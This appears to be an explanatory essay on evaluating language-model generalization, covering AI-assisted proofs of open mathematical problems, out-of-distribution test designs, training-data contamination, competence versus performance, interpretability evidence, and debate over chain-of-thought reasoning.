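Most mathematicians would solve none of these 100 problems, so solving 9 is not the poor result it would be on a school test. Knowing the total number of problems gives a rough idea of how often the model would succeed on similar ones, which a list of successes alone can't provide. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, put the cost of finding ten solutions at about $2,000, but that figure doesn't show how often the model succeeded. Leech and colleagues also cite a success rate of 45% from an earlier announcement. Without knowing how OpenAI chose each list, nobody can tell whether the October problems were harder.

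A list of problems set by outsiders avoids this difficulty. In February 2026, mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems that they had solved without publishing the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers attempts at all ten. But The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that people had prompted the model while it worked, against the rules, which makes it harder to tell what the model could do by itself.

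People's contribution to the October results was mostly choosing the problems and writing the prompts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues found that only ten results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Outsiders can check the proofs, but they can't rerun the model or search its training data for related work.

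### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Equivalently, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to $X$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{X}$. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day.

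Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. In the statement that accompanied the proof, Alpöge traces it to an argument by Stepanov for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a function with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because this would require something like a derivative of a whole number.

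Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and apply them to the real problem. This led to chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition of a zero. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or 1,000 lifts when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and describes tens of similar moments.

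The timeline covers about six weeks, starting in early October. By the end, Claude was using mathematics that Alpöge admits to having little mastery of. Alpöge released only the Lean code because a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long, but expects much shorter arguments to follow.

This problem is harder than the cycle double cover conjecture, but the result is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because the approach was chosen by an expert who had been preparing for the problem since their student days. The division of credit also rests on one participant's account, and that participant works for the model's developer. Even on that account, Claude did more than fill in routine details.

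### New answers, combinations and methods

A solution to an open problem can be new in three ways. It may give a correct answer that nobody had before, however someone found it. It may also combine known methods in a new way, or introduce a new method that other people can then use on other problems.

The answers to the solved problems are all new, but the proofs that mathematicians have examined mostly combine known techniques in new ways. Epoch AI concluded in *About FrontierMath* in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant further step. That judgment predates the largest results. Mathematicians will need months to work through the October papers, partly to find out whether they contain important new ideas or are "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques", in the words of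 a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

It can also be unclear where a method came from. In September 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle the dispute, because the proof is correct wherever the method came from.

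The Riemann proof is the best candidate for a new method. Its outline comes from Stepanov, but its substitute for repeated zeros appears to be new. Alpöge also calls one of the two starting ideas "new and shocking" but doesn't say whether a person or Claude had it first. An earlier, related result from August fits the pattern of models building on people's work. Claude found it during a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic presented it as extending "the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas".

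Combining known methods in new ways is a form of out-of-distribution generalization. The small models that learned operations on strings of symbols could solve longer problems made of familiar steps, but each prompt told them which operations to use. A model that proves an open conjecture has to choose the steps from all of mathematics. Most human research also combines known methods, so it would be odd not to call it reasoning when a model does it. But success at combining known methods doesn't show that a model could solve a problem that requires a new one.

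Open problems have a disadvantage as out-of-distribution tests, because how far a problem was from the training data becomes clear only after someone has solved it and experts have studied the proof. An experimenter who asks for sums in base 9 knows exactly what has changed from the usual task, but as Epoch AI points out, nobody can know in advance whether solving an open problem will require new theory.

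### A record search with a technique from 2006

Searches for unusual elliptic curves have produced new answers almost entirely with existing methods. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, and mathematicians look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are fractions. For example, $y^2=x^3-2$ has the solution $x=3$, $y=5$, from which a standard construction produces $x=1.29$, $y=0.383$, and then infinitely many others. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate infinite families like this one. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

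In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve with rank at least 28, and in 2024 Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one with rank at least 29. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude then beat that record in days. According to *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, Alpöge and a colleague announced curves of rank 30 and 31 in August, and by November 2026 two groups using AI had raised the record to 32. The searchers found three curves with rank at least 32 after going through about $10^{19}$ curves, according to an estimate by Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part.

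All the new curves came from Elkies's 2006 technique, which slices a particular surface to produce promising candidates. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb calls AI a real participant in the search, but notes that two decades ago a human built the geometric object behind the records. Li has since extended the technique by finding several more surfaces that work. Blair Butler, one of the record holders, thinks settling whether ranks are bounded would take a "genuine new idea". Lewis Combes, another record holder, sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

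No model could have recalled these curves from training data, so the problem had no known answer to retrieve. But a conventional program that tried enough candidates could in principle have found them. A new answer is therefore evidence of reasoning only when blind search is unlikely to find it.

### Many attempts and heavy training

Blind search works for elliptic curves because a program can generate and test each candidate with little computation. It can also find some counterexamples, since one case is enough to refute a general claim. But only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples. A general proof is much harder to reach by luck. If a proof had 50 steps and each step offered just ten choices, there would be $10^{50}$ possible sequences, $10^{31}$ times the number of curves in the rank search.

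Publishing only successes is also less misleading with open problems than with an ordinary benchmark. When a company reports the best of many multiple-choice runs, some of the score is luck, but a valid proof is still valid even if the company hides a hundred failed attempts. Readers do need to know about those failures to estimate how reliable the model is.

Repeated attempts do affect that estimate. If each of 10,000 agents had one chance in 2,000 of proving a theorem, and their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier-Stokes, at a cost of millions of dollars. Those agents worked together, so the calculation is only illustrative, but a success with that many agents is weak evidence of how a single agent would perform. The October results are better evidence of ordinary performance, because most needed only one agent.

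Heavy training on mathematics raises a different doubt, because a model may have practised proving theorems on a very large scale even if the particular theorem is new to it. Howlett notes that AI companies are investing heavily in pure mathematics, and the subject is well suited to training in which a program provides the rewards. According to eWeek, OpenAI described the model that disproved a conjecture about unit distances in May 2026 as general-purpose and not specifically trained for mathematics. That description rules out a specialized system, but a general-purpose model may still have had a great deal of mathematical training.

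The results strongly support the claim that some models can find long, correct arguments that nobody had found before, across many areas of mathematics. Training on solved problems doesn't mean that the models recalled these proofs. Mathematicians also train for years on solved problems before they solve new ones. The training matters more when someone uses the results to predict how a model will perform in a field where it has had less practice.

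### Outside mathematics

Mathematics is unusually well suited to long arguments because its premises are explicit and an agent can often catch a wrong step before building on it. In law, medicine or history, people may disagree about the premises or lack important facts, and no program can certify the conclusion. Success in mathematics makes it more plausible that a model could follow a long argument in those fields once it has the facts, but it is little evidence that the model could work out which facts are missing.

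Performance on other tests has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in the same month that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, partly because of the harness, and it later fell far short of the training method that Epoch had withheld. In an empirical field, a closer counterpart to an open problem would be a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run. The result would not be in the training data, and running the experiment would check the prediction, as Lean checks a proof in mathematics.

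## What the tests share, where they differ, and the objections to them

Every test so far checks whether a model's answers stay correct when it can rely less on familiar material, but the tests differ in what they control.

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | Training data known? | People tested? | How easily later training absorbs the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal practice for every model | How much each model has practised the type of test | The test questions | Partly | No | Already absorbed, and the design allows for it |
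| Changed rules and alphabets | One rule of a familiar task | The method of solution | No | On the analogies only | Easily, but a program can make new versions |
| Altered school problems | Names, numbers, irrelevant details | The method and, roughly, the difficulty | Rarely | On one newly written set | Easily, unless the new versions stay private |
| Larger puzzles | The number of steps | The rules | No | No | Fairly easily, because a program can write out solutions |
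| Small models trained from scratch | Rules, lengths or combinations | The type of problem | Yes | No | Not at all, since the experimenters do the training |
| Reinforcement learning tested outside its tasks | Difficulty, method or subject | The starting model | Only the last stage | No | Easily, once published |
| ARC-AGI | The rule of each puzzle or game | The format | No | Yes | The format easily, hidden puzzles only through a leak |
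| Cutoff dates and withheld methods | When the material appeared | Usually the kind of problem | Mostly for models of old text, otherwise only the date | No | Within one model generation, except for models of old text |
| Open mathematical problems | Whether anyone knows the answer | The standard of proof | No | Indirectly, since mathematicians had tried | As soon as someone publishes a solution |

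The strongest claims are about commercial models whose training data is secret, but experimenters know all the training data only when they train small models themselves, so no design can test those commercial models with full knowledge of their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that nobody has yet tried a true hold-out for language models, by which they mean a strict separation of training and test data, verified on open training data.

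### Secret training data

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can't be sure what lies outside it. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o, diagrams of pulley systems written as code. The models had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it multiplies a person's pull. Robertson and Wolff could only "deem it unlikely" that the models had trained on such problems. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a toy setting. The researchers trained a model from scratch on simple stories with essentially no typing errors, so a story with errors was certainly unfamiliar.

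Access to the training data is of limited help. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the reworded test items they had found in Olmo 3's training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these items. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates of CodeForces problems and 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP exercises.

The best reply is that secrecy about training data weakens the evidence from passes much more than the evidence from failures. A model that passes an altered problem might have been trained on similar ones, but such training would make a failure even stronger evidence against a general procedure.

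A series of tests can also expose a shortcut when nobody knows the training data. In the pulley study, GPT-4o did best but gave the exact answer only 26.1% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. The number of pulleys was the strongest predictor of the models' estimates, which suggests they were mostly counting pulleys. Robertson and Wolff then asked the models which of two systems had the greater mechanical advantage. The models could usually tell a working system from a random jumble of the same parts, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.8. The score was only 0.46, about what guessing would give, when the parts of the non-working system were connected but passed no force to the weight.

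### People on altered tasks

People also do worse when a task becomes unfamiliar, so a drop in a model's score doesn't by itself distinguish it from a person. In an early comparison, *Structured, flexible, and robust* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2022) asked people and GPT-3 to plan how to reach 28 goals, from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof, and to explain 28 unusual events. In a harder condition, responses couldn't use the most common noun from the first group's answers to the same prompt. In the hardest, they couldn't use any of the concrete nouns from those answers. Other people rated the responses from 1 to 7 without knowing which were GPT-3's.

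Both people and GPT-3 got worse as the restrictions grew, but GPT-3 declined more. The banned words came from people's own answers, so the bans should have hindered people at least as much as GPT-3. The researchers had also discarded GPT-3's most garbled responses before the rating. GPT-3's larger decline is therefore fairly good evidence that it depended more on predictable answers than people did, but it is little evidence about models four years newer.

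The comparison also shows that experimenters can answer the objection by testing people on both versions and comparing the drops. Without human scores, they may assume that a competent person would get everything right. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", in which critics score a machine against an inflated picture of human ability. Most rows of the table have no human scores. Where they exist, they don't always favour people. On the shuffled-alphabet analogies, people's accuracy fell far less than GPT-4's, but most of the newer models tested on the two-place version beat the human average.

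### Competence and performance

A student who knows the material can still fail an exam because of nerves. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence (the underlying knowledge or capacity) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

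Firestone's examples show how to test whether a failure reflects a lack of competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees fail because they lack the competence.

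The same approach has given both kinds of result for machines. Some image networks confidently label abstract patterns as familiar objects, such as crossword puzzles. When people have to choose from the networks' labels, they agree with the networks more often than chance, so the restricted choice explains part of the strange behaviour. But nine networks remained at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone considered the likely obstacles and concluded that this difference was probably deep.

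Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models and describe three kinds of obstacle:

- The test may require an unrelated skill, such as counting positions in a shuffled alphabet. It may also give people more help. In one comparison on sentences with nested clauses, people got instructions, training and feedback, while the models got none. With a few examples in the prompt, later models did as well as people or better.
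- The model may not have enough computation. The same model can fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write a longer chain of thought.
- One internal process may interfere with another. Small networks that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, formed a general method but still did badly on new sums until further training removed the answers they had memorized.

The clock example shows that failure on new items doesn't prove a general procedure is missing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding tests of the same ability lowered scores, most of all for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding test could therefore make an ability seem to emerge with size when smaller models already had some of it.

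Not everyone accepts the distinction between competence and performance for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir's view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". The paper suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in how it answers prompts. A model might give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" and still choose the wrong sentence when asked which is better.

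Katzir's view is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where GPT-6 Astra, with the same parameters, scored 37 points higher once the software stopped discarding its reasoning. But people can excuse any failure as a "performance limit", just as they can dismiss any success as a "shortcut". Someone who blames an obstacle should name it and show that removing it restores the score without doing part of the task for the model. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning meets that condition. Letting GPT-4 write code for the alphabet problems meets it less clearly, because the code also removed the unfamiliar material.

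### Published tests and broad training

Once researchers publish a test, developers may train on it, deliberately or not. Robertson and Wolff therefore keep their pulley diagrams off the web and share them only on request. This makes the results harder for others to check, and it protects the diagrams only partly, because running the test meant sending them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers. If developers do train on a test, the original result is still good evidence about the models tested at the time, but a later model's high score on the same items can't show that the weakness is gone.

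A more basic objection is that developers can simply train on almost every useful task. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid aim but make two replies. First, developers who follow this strategy should say so, because readers of a test score usually assume that the test items were kept separate from the training data. Second, even perfect performance between familiar examples may not be equivalent in practice to generalizing beyond them.

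Suppose hypothetically that 95% of users' requests are familiar to a model, and that it handles 98% of those correctly but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, so most users would have little reason to care about the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar requests. But the unfamiliar requests cause about 61% of its mistakes. If a project consists of 20 requests, and each independently has a 5% chance of being unfamiliar, about 64% of projects contain at least one unfamiliar request. Broad training therefore makes the distinction less important for short, routine requests than for long projects.

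### Inspecting a model's internal workings

Looking inside a model seems a more direct way to learn which procedure it uses than altering the problems it is given. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, often by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a recognizable method.

The best evidence that a model's internal mechanisms can predict its behaviour outside the training distribution comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). One of its tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The researchers first found where Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower amount. To predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly,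 they copied the activity at those locations from its run on that question into its runs on familiar questions. If the answers to the familiar questions changed as the correct method implies, they predicted that the model would get the new question right.

This method was the best predictor on eight of ten kinds of altered problem. When the researchers changed the currency sign from dollars to lira, it scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the model's own confidence scored 0.63. But to use the method, researchers must first know the correct procedure for solving the problem and find it in the network. The method had little or no advantage on MMLU, probably because questions on law and algebra share no procedure to look for.

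Explanations of a model's internal workings can also fail outside the data that researchers used to find them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small models to match brackets, then compressed part of their internal activity to make it easier to interpret. On familiar bracket patterns, a version with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the compressed version would have underestimated the model. Another simplified version did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, so relying on that one would have led to an overestimate.

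Circuits have similar problems:

- *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.
- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that variants of the same task can rely on different circuits. This could mean that the model has several narrow methods, but it is hard to be sure while the circuits themselves are unstable.
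- *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most circuits reproduce a model's correct answers much better than its errors, so they are of limited use for explaining why an altered problem defeats it.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) states that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Outsiders also can't examine the internal activity of most commercial models. For now, evidence from internal activity can supplement out-of-distribution tests, especially by showing whether an obstacle caused a failure, but it can't replace them. Researchers still need altered problems to check whether an explanation holds beyond the examples it came from.

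### The dispute over the word "reasoning"

Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a dispute over whether a model's chain of thought shows its method, which would let researchers learn the method without these tests. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind the shuffled-alphabet tests, says that training models to write a chain of thought improves their results, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside them and much of it can be removed. In one study of open reasoning models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

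Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, goes further, with a working hypothesis that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the intermediate text makes a useful continuation more likely, and its meaning may be incidental. His group found that training a model on wrong or irrelevant steps didn't reduce its accuracy on a formal task. That result doesn't hold for every task, since the small bracket-matching models did far worse when dots replaced their written steps.

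Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the company's model reasons as a person would, and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind its proof about unit distances. But OpenAI had released a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, so readers can't use it to check how the model worked. Bubeck also attributes Apple's puzzle results to a training quirk in obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. This claim is testable, and Bubeck agrees that revisiting the experiments would be interesting.

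Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *What is reasoning?*, by Lawrence and Maasch, defines reasoning as a learnable, rule-governed process, so correct answers alone can't establish it. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever people call it. These positions concern different claims, and a missing out-of-distribution test affects each differently.

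The lack of an out-of-distribution (OOD) test hardly weakens the claim that a model does a task. An ordinary test can support that claim if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. A model that answers 380 of 400 new questions correctly has an accuracy of about 95%, give or take two points, on questions of that kind. If the task is to produce a mathematical proof, one successful check of the proof is enough.

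The claim that a model uses a general procedure has very little support without an OOD test, because a shortcut can produce the same score on familiar questions. Evidence from the model's internals can partly make up for the missing test when the task is narrow and the method for solving it is known.

Without an OOD test, the claim that a model will succeed on new tasks is uncertain, and more so the further those tasks are from the tested ones. Evidence of a general procedure in one area isn't enough to establish the claim, since a new task may need different knowledge or more steps than the model can complete reliably. A single general procedure isn't always necessary either, because a model with many narrow methods may have one that works. The most useful test is a sample of the new tasks. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records will learn more by having its doctors check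 the model's summaries of a few hundred of its own records than from any score on base-9 addition or ARC-AGI.
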